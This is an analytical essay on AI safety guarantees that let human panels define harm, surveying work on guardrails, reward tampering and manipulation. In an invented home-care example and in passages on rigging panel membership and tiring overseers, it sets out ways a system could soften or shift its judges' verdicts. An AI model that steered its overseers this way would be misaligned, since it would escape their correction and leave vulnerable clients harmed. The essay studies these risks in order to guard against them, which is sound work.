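# When an AI system can influence the people who decide what counts as harm

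## Why a safety guarantee might leave the definition of harm to people

A safety guarantee for an AI system is an upper limit, proved or estimated, on the probability that the system causes harm. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already have to pass strict safety certification, and some researchers want a comparable standard for AI systems that act on their own. A guarantee depends on what counts as harm. A designer can try to write a definition, or can name a group of people, the judges, and count as harmful whatever they judge to be harmful. Their decision on whether a given outcome is harmful is their verdict. Relying on judges means the designer doesn't have to define harm, which philosophers have never agreed on how to do. But a capable system may be able to change what the judges think, and so change what counts as harm.

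### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety guarantee from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that uses the world model to check whether the system meets the specification, and produces evidence that other people can audit. At best, the evidence is a proof that the system never violates the specification. Otherwise, it may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computing.

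How hard this is depends heavily on the task. One of their examples is an AI that translates programs from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave as the old one did and to lack certain kinds of security hole, and the world model covers little more than the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Another is a household robot, whose specification requires, among other things, that no harm comes to the people in the home. Programmers know how to state that two programs behave alike, at least in simple cases, but nobody has an agreed formal statement of the robot's no-harm requirement. The harm predicate is the part of a specification that marks each outcome as harm or not.

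A guarantee is also only as good as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps warrants confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand per step, that is about 90%. This calculation only covers mistakes about what will happen, so a system could satisfy a badly chosen harm predicate with certainty and still do a great deal of damage.

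### Harm as a yes-or-no variable

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, write harm as a variable H, which equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. They propose a guardrail, a check that runs each time the system is about to act and blocks the action if the probability that H = 1 exceeds a set threshold. In the simplest case, and for a single theory of how the world works, the calculation is

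$$P(H=1 \mid s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; P_{\text{harm}}(H=1 \mid s')$$

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is the proposed action and *s′* is a situation that might follow. The world model supplies P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that taking action *a* in situation *s* leads to *s′*. P_harm is the harm predicate turned into a probability, which is how likely *s′* is to count as harm. The guardrail multiplies the two probabilities for every possible *s′* and adds up the products.

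But nobody knows which theory of the world is true. Bengio and colleagues picture a committee of wise people, each with a different theory that fits the evidence, one of whom is right. If their estimates are averaged, the others can outweigh that person. Suppose three equally plausible theories put the risk of some action at 1%, 2% and 20%. The average is just under 8%, so a 10% threshold would allow the action, even though the most cautious estimate is above it. The guardrail therefore uses the most cautious theory that is still plausible. The 2024 paper proves that this estimate is, with high probability, at least as large as the true risk, provided the true theory had some weight in the system's starting beliefs.

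A simulated game offered ten options and "exploded" and ended if a reward went above a fixed limit. At its most cautious setting, the guardrail kept explosions rare, but only by rejecting almost every action.

Each member of that committee holds a theory, and the method assumes that one of these theories is correct. The members do not decide what counts as harm, though their theories can differ on how to interpret the specification of harm as well as on what will happen. In the game, one line was enough to define H as a reward above the limit. Outside the game, the method does not require the developer to write a definition, only to build some process that generates data about harm. Bengio and colleagues left building that process to future work.

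A newer design keeps this division of labour. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail compares two predicted probabilities of harm, one if the predictor answers and one if it does not, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. The proof gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. LawZero, the organisation developing the design, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The designer chooses which event counts as harmful, and the proof does not address whether that choice is right.

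### Writing the definition directly

*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) found that most people who write about harm from algorithms don't define it. Those who do mostly borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined harm as a setback to an interest. In his sense, a person has an interest in anything whose condition leaves them better or worse off. This definition is a sensible starting point, but no verifier can check whether an outcome meets it.

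Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a definition that a computer could apply. It needs a causal model, meaning a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. It also needs a utility *u* for each outcome, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the person concerned, and a default utility *d*. An event harms someone if it leads to an outcome *o* and two conditions hold:

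- *u*(*o*) is lower than *d*.
- There is some alternative event such that the actual event, rather than the alternative, caused *o* rather than a better outcome.

Without the condition about the default, every failure to do someone a favour would count as harm. When a diner leaves no tip, the waiter is worse off than with one, but whether the diner has harmed the waiter depends on the default. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the natural default is the utility of being tipped, so the diner harms the waiter. In much of Europe, the natural default is the utility of not being tipped, so there is no harm, even though the causal model and the utilities can be the same as in the American case.

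Whether an action counts as harm can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary vehicle. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, and the collision is eight seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If we score the outcomes 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the collision, and set the default at 1, the car harmed Bob by the definition. The manufacturer can reply that the only other option in the car's design was to do nothing, which would have been worse, and Beckers and colleagues have a stricter grade of harm that excludes such cases. Bob can answer that the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved around the vehicle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car harmed him in the strict sense as well.

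*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares outcomes with a default action instead of a default level of utility. It counts as harm any amount by which a person is worse off than they would have been under the default action, and it counts gains separately. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. Compared with no treatment, however, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients it kills who would otherwise have lived.

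I think these definitions are useful, because a designer who ignored them would miss the difference between the two treatments. But somebody still has to supply the utilities, the default and the options. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default and count that as a strength. On their account, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life are disagreeing about the default. This clarifies the disagreement, but an engineer still needs a number for the default. Asking the person affected doesn't always help either, because, as Diberardino and colleagues note, people who have adapted to bad conditions may not feel a setback that is obvious to everyone else.

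### Handing the question to people

Something easier to measure than harm, such as hospital admissions, may be an unreliable substitute for it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy can track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a system optimises for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Human judges can at least look at an outcome that nobody foresaw and call it terrible.

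People can also give the answer some authority. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of research priorities in AI safety, treats disagreement over how AI should behave as fundamentally unsolvable, but points out that many institutions settle disagreements acceptably by voting. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise think collective deliberation should ideally set the risk criteria. But they put a pool of human judges who go by intuition at only level 1 on their scale of specifications, which runs from 0 (no specification) to 7 and ranks each by how much safety it would give if it worked.

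A designer can defer to people in at least three ways.

A sitting panel of real people looks at outcomes and rules on whether they are harmful, much as a film board watches a film and decides which ages may see it. But a guardrail needs an answer before the system acts, when the panel has no outcome to look at yet. So something has to predict the panel's ruling, and H = 1 then means "the panel will call this harmful".

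A model can be trained to predict the panel's judgments, much as an email spam filter learns from messages that users have marked as junk and predicts how they would label the next one. Chatbot developers do something similar, using terms from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. A reward function gives a numerical score to what happens, and training adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. When nobody can write a suitable reward function, developers collect human ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions as the score.

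A reward model can serve as a harm predicate only with some care. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that can be satisfied completely, so that the pressure to optimise stops there, whereas a reward function may always allow a higher score. They add that even unlimited human data usually fits many different reward functions, and that people generally cannot inspect a learned reward model to see what it has learned. Bengio and colleagues object in a 2026 paper that training on human feedback rewards a system's outputs for their effect on the evaluators. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes the familiar result, a chatbot that panders to its users' opinions.

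Dalrymple and colleagues allow a harm predicate to refer to how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. A family may reason similarly when deciding on treatment for an unconscious relative, by asking what she would choose if she knew all the facts and had time to think. Because the group is hypothetical, no one can persuade it to change its judgment, which is part of its appeal as a safeguard. But the system can't consult the group either, so it has to estimate that judgment from what actual people say and do.

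### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Judges need information to decide what is harmful, and they often get it from the system itself. A panel that knows nothing about a chemical cannot say whether spilling it is harmful. A designer therefore has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence, rather than forbid the system from influencing what judges think at all.

Informing someone means giving them accurate and relevant facts and leaving the conclusion to them. Persuading someone means offering reasons for a particular conclusion, which they can weigh and reject. Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from both rational persuasion and coercion, but Cohen (2025) holds in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it. Some philosophers define it as influence that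 bypasses a person's reasoning, some as trickery and some as pressure. One well-known account requires the influence to be hidden. That covers subliminal messages and misdirection, but people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those are easy to notice.

The line between informing and manipulating is no clearer. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true and give the same information, so it is unclear whether a surgeon who picks the first to get a yes is informing the patient or manipulating them. Choosing which facts to present raises a similar doubt, since nutrition labels may nudge shoppers to think about health instead of taste without containing anything false. Some defenders of such nudges reply that every presentation has to put something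 first, so choosing the order on purpose cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a packed subway car who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse him for bumping his rival on purpose.

An AI system that reports to judges faces the surgeon's choice in every report, because it has to choose which facts to include, how to order them and how to word them. A designer could specify that the system must not manipulate the judges, but a verifier would then need a formal definition of manipulation, and philosophers still dispute whether the cases that come up in ordinary reporting count as manipulation.

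## How the definition becomes circular when the system can reach the judges

A designer who defers to judges expects their verdicts to restrict what the system may do. If the system can change those verdicts, the restriction depends partly on the behaviour that it should restrict. The argument goes like this:

1. An outcome is harmful if and only if the judges' verdict is that it is harmful.
2. Their verdict depends on the outcome, but also on the judges: what they believe, what they care about, how tired they are and who sits on the panel.
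3. Some of the system's actions affect the judges in these ways.
4. So two actions can leave everyone else in exactly the same condition and still lead to different verdicts.
5. By step 1, the outcome is then harmful after one action and harmless after the other. The system can make an outcome harmless by definition without improving anything for anyone.

The designer chooses step 1, and few people would deny step 2. Step 3 depends on the system. A program that only translates code has little opportunity to change a panel's mind, while one that writes the panel's briefings has many opportunities, though how much such briefings influence people would have to be measured.

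The same problem appears in the guardrail's formula, which adds up the risk over every situation that might follow an action. If verdicts define harm, each of those situations has two parts:

$$P(H=1 \mid s,a) = \sum_{o,\,j} P(o,j \mid s,a)\; P_{\text{harm}}(H=1 \mid o,j)$$

Here *o* is what happens to the people the action affects, and *j* is the state of the judges when they give their verdict. An action can bring the total below the threshold by making *o* better or by making *j* more lenient, and the total doesn't show which happened.

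This worry dates back to at least 2005. Hibbard reports in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter raised it then about AIXI, his theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. Hutter noted that an AI rewarded by humans might get more reward by manipulating or threatening them. Hibbard admits that his own 2001 proposal has this flaw. He had suggested that AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. Such a system might alter people so that they look happy.

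### An invented example: planning home-care visits

In this invented example, a city uses an AI system to plan care workers' visits to elderly people at home. The system looks for the plan that saves the most money. A plan passes if there is at most a 5% chance that a panel of residents will call its results harmful.

Plan A shortens the workers' driving routes and saves 10 units of money. The panel would call it harmful with probability 4%, no matter when it was asked.

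Plan B replaces most visits with phone calls and saves 25. Some clients miss meals, and some lie on the floor for hours after a fall. There is a 60% probability that today's panel would call this harmful. But under the plan, the system also writes monthly reports to the panel. Every figure in them is correct, but they open with clients who enjoy the phone calls and put the falls in an appendix. After a year of these reports, the probability is down to 3%. If somebody independent gave the panel accurate evidence instead, it would be 55%.

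Plan C replaces some evening visits with sensors that alert a nurse, and saves 18. The panel suspects that the sensors miss falls, so today the probability is 30%. During the year a hospital tests the sensors and finds that nurses now reach clients sooner. After the panel sees this evidence, the probability is 4%.

| Plan | Saving | Today's panel | Panel after a year of the plan | Panel with accurate, independent evidence |
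|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| B | 25 | 60% | 3% | 55% |
| C | 18 | 30% | 4% | 4% |

Clients on plan B miss the same meals whichever verdict the city uses, but the choice of verdict changes which plan the system picks. If the city uses the later verdict, which the judges give after the system has acted, all three plans pass and the system picks B because it saves the most. If the city uses today's verdict, only A passes. This rules out B, but it also rules out C, which the panel itself would accept if it knew more. If the city uses the verdict of an accurately and independently informed panel, A and C pass and the system picks C.

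A verifier could correctly prove that plan B passes under the later verdict, because the chance of a bad verdict really is 3%. A better world model wouldn't help either. Plan B passes because the model accurately predicts how the reports will affect the panel. A model too crude to predict that effect would put the chance of a bad verdict near 60% and block the plan.

The city can't solve this by forbidding every change in the panel's verdict, because plan C depends on such a change. The changes differ in their cause. Accurate evidence lowers the probability for plan B by 5 percentage points, while the system's reports lower it by 57.

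### Constraints, and systems that aren't trying to influence anyone

Hutter and Hibbard wrote about agents that maximise human approval. The home-care system maximises savings and treats harm only as a limit. This helps, because the system gains nothing by pushing plan A's 4% down to zero. It has an incentive to influence the judges only on plans that save a lot of money and would otherwise fail, but those are the plans the limit is meant to stop.

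The system can influence the panel without aiming to. Suppose the software generates thousands of versions of plan B, each with a different template for the monthly report, discards every version above 5% and ranks the rest by savings. Nothing in the program refers to changing anyone's mind. Most versions fail the 5% test, and the ones that pass have reports that happen to soften the panel's verdict. These versions save more than any other plan, so one of them ranks first.

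*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar search in which cameras take the place of the panel. A planner looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people watching through the cameras, and some of the actions it finds tamper with the cameras.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has an intent if it can be understood as planning around the effect of that influence on its objective. A system may fail to act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little training. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a system may also learn to manipulate people when its designers never wanted it to. Longer planning horizons give it more opportunities. A recommender system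 can't get a user addicted with one video, but it might with hundreds, and the home-care system has a year of reports through which it could influence people.

Even a system that only makes predictions can benefit from changing people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can score higher by predicting better or by making users easier to predict.

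When Bengio and colleagues designed their guardrail in 2024, they noted that an agent might steer towards unusual situations in which harm occurs but the records show none. Their defence uses two theories of what H = 1 means, one that harm has occurred and the other that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are right, both theories fit every observation equally well, so a sufficiently cautious guardrail should keep both. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

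This defence works only if harm can happen without being recorded. If the panel's verdict is what makes an outcome harmful, the two theories are the same, and the guardrail has no more cautious theory to fall back on. The designer could add a separate rule that tampering with the panel counts as harm, but would then have to define tampering, which brings back the unsolved problem of defining manipulation.

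### Four ways to change a verdict

The reports in plan B change what the judges believe. They lead the panel to think that the clients are doing well when the clients aren't. A city that suspected this could compare the panel's beliefs with the hospital's records of falls, so an auditor at least has something to check.

**The standards they apply.** The panel might know about every fall and still change its verdict, because after a year of phone calls a daily visit seems extravagant. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender system that optimises for immediate enjoyment. It may show more and more short, fast videos, and its users may gradually lose interest in anything longer. Nobody has told them anything false, and it is hard to say how much of the change the system caused, since tastes change anyway. One approach, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable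 Reward Functions* (2024), is to compare how people's standards develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing.

A system could influence the circumstances in which the panel judges, for example by sending it 300 cases on a Friday afternoon or offering its members a share of the savings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a similar influence could develop without being planned. People who have to approve an AI agent's actions all day stop paying close attention. A tired overseer approves a plan because its summary reads well, and if the developers count that approval as a success, further training produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim. Overseers then have even less reason to think hard. The paper presents this loop as a risk and does not demonstrate it in a deployed system, though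 the approval fatigue that starts it is better documented. To protect overseers' judgment, the paper recommends breaks, rotation between tasks, and keeping the job away from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved.

A verdict can change without any judge changing their mind if the system changes who the judges are or how their views are counted. Suppose five members of a nine-person panel think plan B is harmful and four don't, so the majority verdict is that it is harmful. The system then proposes splitting the panel into three districts of three, with a majority of districts deciding the verdict. If three of the objectors sit in one district and one sits in each of the others, two of the three districts vote that the plan is harmless, and the verdict flips.

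*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) gives the most thorough survey of such methods. It considers AI systems that follow the combined values of a whole society. Those values depend on whose values count, how they are measured and how they are combined, and someone can manipulate each of these. In Baum's starkest example, someone wants an AI system to adopt a particular ethical view and kills everybody who disagrees with it. If the system follows the values of everyone alive, it will then adopt that view. Baum adds that such a system might give people an incentive to kill. His milder examples come mostly from elections, such as telling opponents the wrong day to vote or refusing employees time off to vote. Someone can also distort the measurement of values by using loaded questions in a survey. If AI systems ever get a vote, somebody could win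 by copying the software.

The manipulators in Baum's survey are mostly people, but an AI system that plans its own actions could use many of the same methods. Hibbard considered this problem for a system that tries to raise people's average rating of the world. If three people give ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7. If the unhappy person dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 0.9. Hibbard keeps dead people in the calculation with a rating of zero, so the death lowers the average to 0.6 instead. His system also counts only the people alive when it makes its plan, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

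Changing people's values is not always objectionable. Teaching ethics changes them, and so did the campaign for women's suffrage, which also changed whose views counted. A designer therefore needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Baum argues that society's combined values cannot provide one, because those values depend partly on which changes are allowed.

### Whether the judges make an outcome harmful or find out that it is

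Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if whether it applies to something depends on how certain people would respond to that thing. For example, a joke is funny if it amuses suitable people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* gives the general form, in which something has the property if and only if a certain subject would have a certain response to it in certain circumstances. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) describes such an account of wrongness, with disapproval as the response.

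A harm predicate that defers to judges has this form too, with the panel as the subject and its verdict as the response. The home-care city left the circumstances almost entirely open, since it would accept any verdict the panel gave a year into the plan. People are more careful about which circumstances count when they judge jokes. If a comedian pumps laughing gas into the theatre, nobody concludes from the laughter that the jokes have become funnier. Likewise, a designer can accept that harm depends on people's responses and still refuse to count the response of a panel that has spent a year reading the system's reports.

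Requiring judges to be in whatever condition they need to be in to get harm right doesn't fill the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an example: a shape is circular if and only if a perfect detector of circles would believe that it is circular. This is true, but the same kind of statement is true of any property, and it doesn't help anyone work out which shapes are circles.

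A much older question is whether a response to something creates a fact about it or detects one. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love exactly those acts that are pious, but Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes how the philosopher Crispin Wright uses this contrast. On his account, the judgments of people with normal eyesight in good light determine which things are red, but not which things are square, because measuring with a ruler can show that a judgment about shape is wrong.

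If the panel detects harm that exists independently of its verdicts, then its later verdict on plan B is a mistake, but there is no independent measure to reveal it. If instead the panel's verdict makes things harmful, the system has changed the facts about harm by changing the panel. Some philosophers accept that people's responses can make facts. Ásta (2010) argues in *Siding with Euthyphro* that, under certain assumptions, showing that a concept is response-dependent can show that people confer the property itself.

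If the facts about harm depend on judges, they also depend on the judges agreeing. Alfano, in *A Danger of Definition; Polar Predicates in Metaethics*, points out that if the gods never all love or all fail to love the same thing, nothing is pious or impious on one of Euthyphro's definitions. A panel that must be unanimous has a similar weakness. If an outcome is harmful only when every member says so, a system that wins over one member makes every outcome harmless under that definition.

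Wright himself doubts that morality works like colour. He can describe a suitable observer of colour without first deciding what is red, as someone with normal eyes who looks in daylight and pays enough attention. For a moral question, he thinks, the judge also has to be morally suitable, and deciding who is morally suitable is a moral question too. A designer who wants a panel of people with good judgment about harm faces the same difficulty. To pick them, the designer needs some view of what harm is, which the panel was supposed to provide.

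Much of a good judge's situation can still be described without moral terms. Wright's list for moral judgments includes making no errors of fact or logic and paying full attention. Such requirements would exclude a panel that had false beliefs about falls or hurried through 300 cases. They would not exclude a well-informed, attentive panel that no longer cared when old people lay on the floor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Simon Blackburn answers this kind of case by arguing that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, that wouldn't make it permissible, and would only mean that everyone had deteriorated.

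### "Wrong by what standard?"

A defender of the later verdict can object that the city handed the question to a panel because nobody could define harm, and the panel has now looked at plan B and called it harmless. On this view, critics who say the panel is wrong must be using some other standard of harm. If they have one, they should write it into the specification and dismiss the panel; otherwise they have no grounds for complaint.

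Courts and sports avoid this dilemma. *Final But Not Infallible. Two Dimensions Of Judicial Decisions* (1998) recounts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument about scorekeepers. In a game, the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But the scorer also has a duty to apply a scoring rule, and spectators can use that rule to criticise the decision. Hart contrasts this with an odd game he calls "scorer's discretion", where the only rule is what the scorer chooses. Similarly, if a court wrongly convicts someone, that person is legally guilty until another court overturns the decision, but the conviction was still a mistake.

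If the panel is like an ordinary scorer, its verdict can determine what the city does and still be wrong. If the panel is instead playing scorer's discretion, as the defender might say, it can't be wrong, but then the safety guarantee only limits the chance that a group of people will say the word "harmful". A city that wanted to protect its elderly residents would have little reason to pay for that guarantee.

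But Hart's scorer has a written rule and the panel doesn't, so the defender can fairly ask what the panel is getting wrong. For plan B, the critic has a good answer that doesn't require a definition of harm. The panel is wrong about how many clients fall and how long they wait for help. If the same people knew the facts, they would probably call the plan harmful. The critic is comparing two verdicts from one panel and preferring the one based on accurate information.

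That preference is still a standard from outside the later verdict. Asking the panel to approve it doesn't help much, since a panel that has read a year of reassuring reports may well say the reports were fine. The city could ask today's panel which verdict should count, but then it has already decided to trust today's panel. So the defender is right that critics need a standard beyond the later verdict, but it doesn't have to be a definition of harm, because a rule about where the panel gets its information would be enough to reject plan B.

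Such a rule doesn't deal with a panel whose standards have changed. Suppose its members know every fact about the falls, nobody has deceived or exhausted them, and after a year with the system they sincerely think plan B is acceptable. Blackburn would say they may have deteriorated. But people who give up an old prejudice also come to accept things they once condemned, and someone who still held the prejudice would say they had deteriorated too. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on how to keep AI from manipulating human desires, argues that the ordinary distinction between guidance and manipulation is deeply incoherent because it rests on mistaken intuitions about free will. If that's right, nobody can write down the distinction exactly as people use it, and a designer will have to decide which changes in standards to accept. Asking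 the panel won't settle it, because its members would probably have called the change a decline a year ago and would call it an improvement now.

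## Choosing whose verdict counts, and at what moment

A specification might count an outcome as harmful "if the panel judges it harmful". Suppose an AI system controls a dam and floods some farmland to spare a town. Farmers and townspeople may disagree about whether that was harmful. Either group's answer may depend on whether they are asked a week or ten years after the flood, and on whether they have read the engineers' log or the system's own summary. People who lived through the flood may also judge it differently than they would have if the gates had stayed shut. So the designer has to specify whose judgment counts, at what time, on what evidence and in which course of events. Whoever writes the training code will decide anything the specification leaves out, perhaps without noticing.

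### Does a verdict define harm, or is it evidence of harm?

If the verdict doesn't define harm, the designer can treat it as evidence of harm, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Heating the thermometer doesn't make the patient ill, and a doctor who wants an accurate diagnosis has no reason to heat it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called direct learning, in which a system treats its users' feedback as evidence of the reward function they intend. The system tries to maximise that function, which it can neither observe nor change, so its only possible reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

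This result depends on three assumptions:

- The feedback affects the world only through what the system does next.
- The feedback reveals nothing about how the world will develop, only about what the users intend.
- The reward does not depend on the feedback itself.

If the verdict defines harm, the last assumption fails. The first assumption is doubtful for any panel that publishes its verdicts, because publishing them can lead to lawsuits.

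Everitt and colleagues illustrate the method with a small grid world in which an agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward program mistakenly gives points for rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent walks past, but the agent can also edit the program itself. An agent that simply maximises its score edits the program so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, then collects both. A direct-learning agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes straight to the user, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects them.

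To learn from feedback, though, the system needs to know how feedback relates to the truth. It needs a likelihood, meaning the probability of each piece of feedback given what is really the case. Suppose a designer assumes that half of all outcomes of some kind are harmful, and that the panel calls 90% of the harmless ones harmless but also 20% of the harmful ones. When the panel calls an outcome harmless, the system calculates

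$$P(H=1 \mid \text{"harmless"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 18\%$$

Now suppose a year of the system's reports has made the panel more lenient, so that it calls 85% of harmful outcomes harmless. A verdict of "harmless" should then leave the probability of harm at about 49%. A system with the correct figure would see that a lenient panel's verdict is very weak evidence, so it would gain nothing by making the panel lenient. A system that still uses the 20% figure would keep putting the probability of harm at 18%. It can be misled in this way without trying to influence anyone.

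The system can't find the right figure by watching the panel, because it sees verdicts and never the harm itself. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer has to specify the likelihood. A common choice is to assume that people are noisily rational, so that the probability of choosing an option *c* rises with its expected value:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

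When β is zero, people choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. This model doesn't describe judges the system has misled, because their errors tend to go in the same direction.

Ordinary human bias doesn't fit the formula either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives framing effects and anchoring as examples. It also cites a proof that behaviour alone can't rule out people consistently doing the opposite of what they want, even if we prefer simpler explanations. Similarly, a panel's record fits the theory that the panel is always right exactly as well as the theory that it is always wrong, so somebody has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

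Another option is to get the judges to decide in the way the developer assumes they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human ratings. One assumption in use is that people prefer whichever behaviour earned more reward, and another is that they prefer whichever wasted fewer opportunities. A developer who knows which rule the raters follow can interpret their answers correctly. Teaching a harm panel to follow a particular rule would resemble a judge instructing a jury. It should make the likelihood more accurate, but the instructions themselves influence the verdict, so a reviewer needs to read them.

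Direct learning has other risks. A system that values information might get it by objectionable means, such as forcibly interrogating the user, an example given by Everitt and colleagues. It may also ignore feedback that it considers uninformative. That is sensible if the judges are mistaken, but a system with a wrong likelihood could dismiss a correct verdict of harm. A designer who treats verdicts as evidence therefore has to justify a number like the 20% above for the panel as it will be after dealing with the system.

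### Which people should judge?

The best judges are the people most likely to be right if their verdicts are evidence about harm, but if the verdicts define harm, the designer needs people with a good claim to decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that both considerations can be reasons to choose the people a harm would affect most directly, who often know more about it.

Giving everyone's judgment equal weight can go badly wrong. If most people labelling text don't recognise antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their majority view will learn that those tropes are harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as choosing judges from the affected group or, where people disagree sharply, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Some people might also get a veto. In one of their examples, copyright holders could refuse to let a chatbot write out their stories,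 even though most users would enjoy it.

If any one judge can declare an outcome harmful, a system has to win over the whole panel to get a verdict of "harmless". But this rule produces more false alarms. If nine judges each have an independent 5% chance of objecting to a harmless plan, at least one will object 37% of the time.

The wording of the question also matters. A townsperson might answer no to "Did the flood harm you?" but yes to "Did the flood harm anyone?" Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from judgments that take everything into account, including moral and legal considerations. They add that the ratings developers collect are often neither. Raters usually judge whether an answer meets a particular standard, such as being harmless, so their ratings are information about that standard rather than the standard itself.

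### A model in which the judges can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* offers a mathematical model for the question of timing. The usual model in reinforcement learning has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The new model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's state of mind, written θ. This includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as beliefs, preferences and moods. The world and the person change together:

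$$\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

This is the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s* with the person in state of mind θ, leads to state *s′* and state of mind θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), so the same event can receive different scores under different states of mind. A reward function can also score events that happen while the person is in another state of mind, as when a sober person has opinions about what they should do when drunk. A harm predicate can be written in this model as a reward function that gives −1 to harmful outcomes and 0 to all others.

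For any single θ, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward by that θ's scores. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best for every θ the person could reach:

$$\nexists\, \pi \;\text{ such that }\; \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \;\text{ for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At each step it either shows him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state of mind. Ordinary Bob scores a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at +10. Converted Bob scores the same steps at +100 and −100. Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while converted Bob wants it always to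 show them, even if he stops believing. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's opinion at that step. The first showing scores −100, because ordinary Bob judges it. Converted Bob judges every later showing and gives it +100. Showing conspiracy theories at all *n* steps therefore totals 100(*n* − 1) − 100, while doing nothing totals 10*n*.

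| Steps | Do nothing every time | Show conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

From three steps on, the system benefits from converting Bob. It turns him into someone he didn't want to be, even though it follows his opinion at every step.

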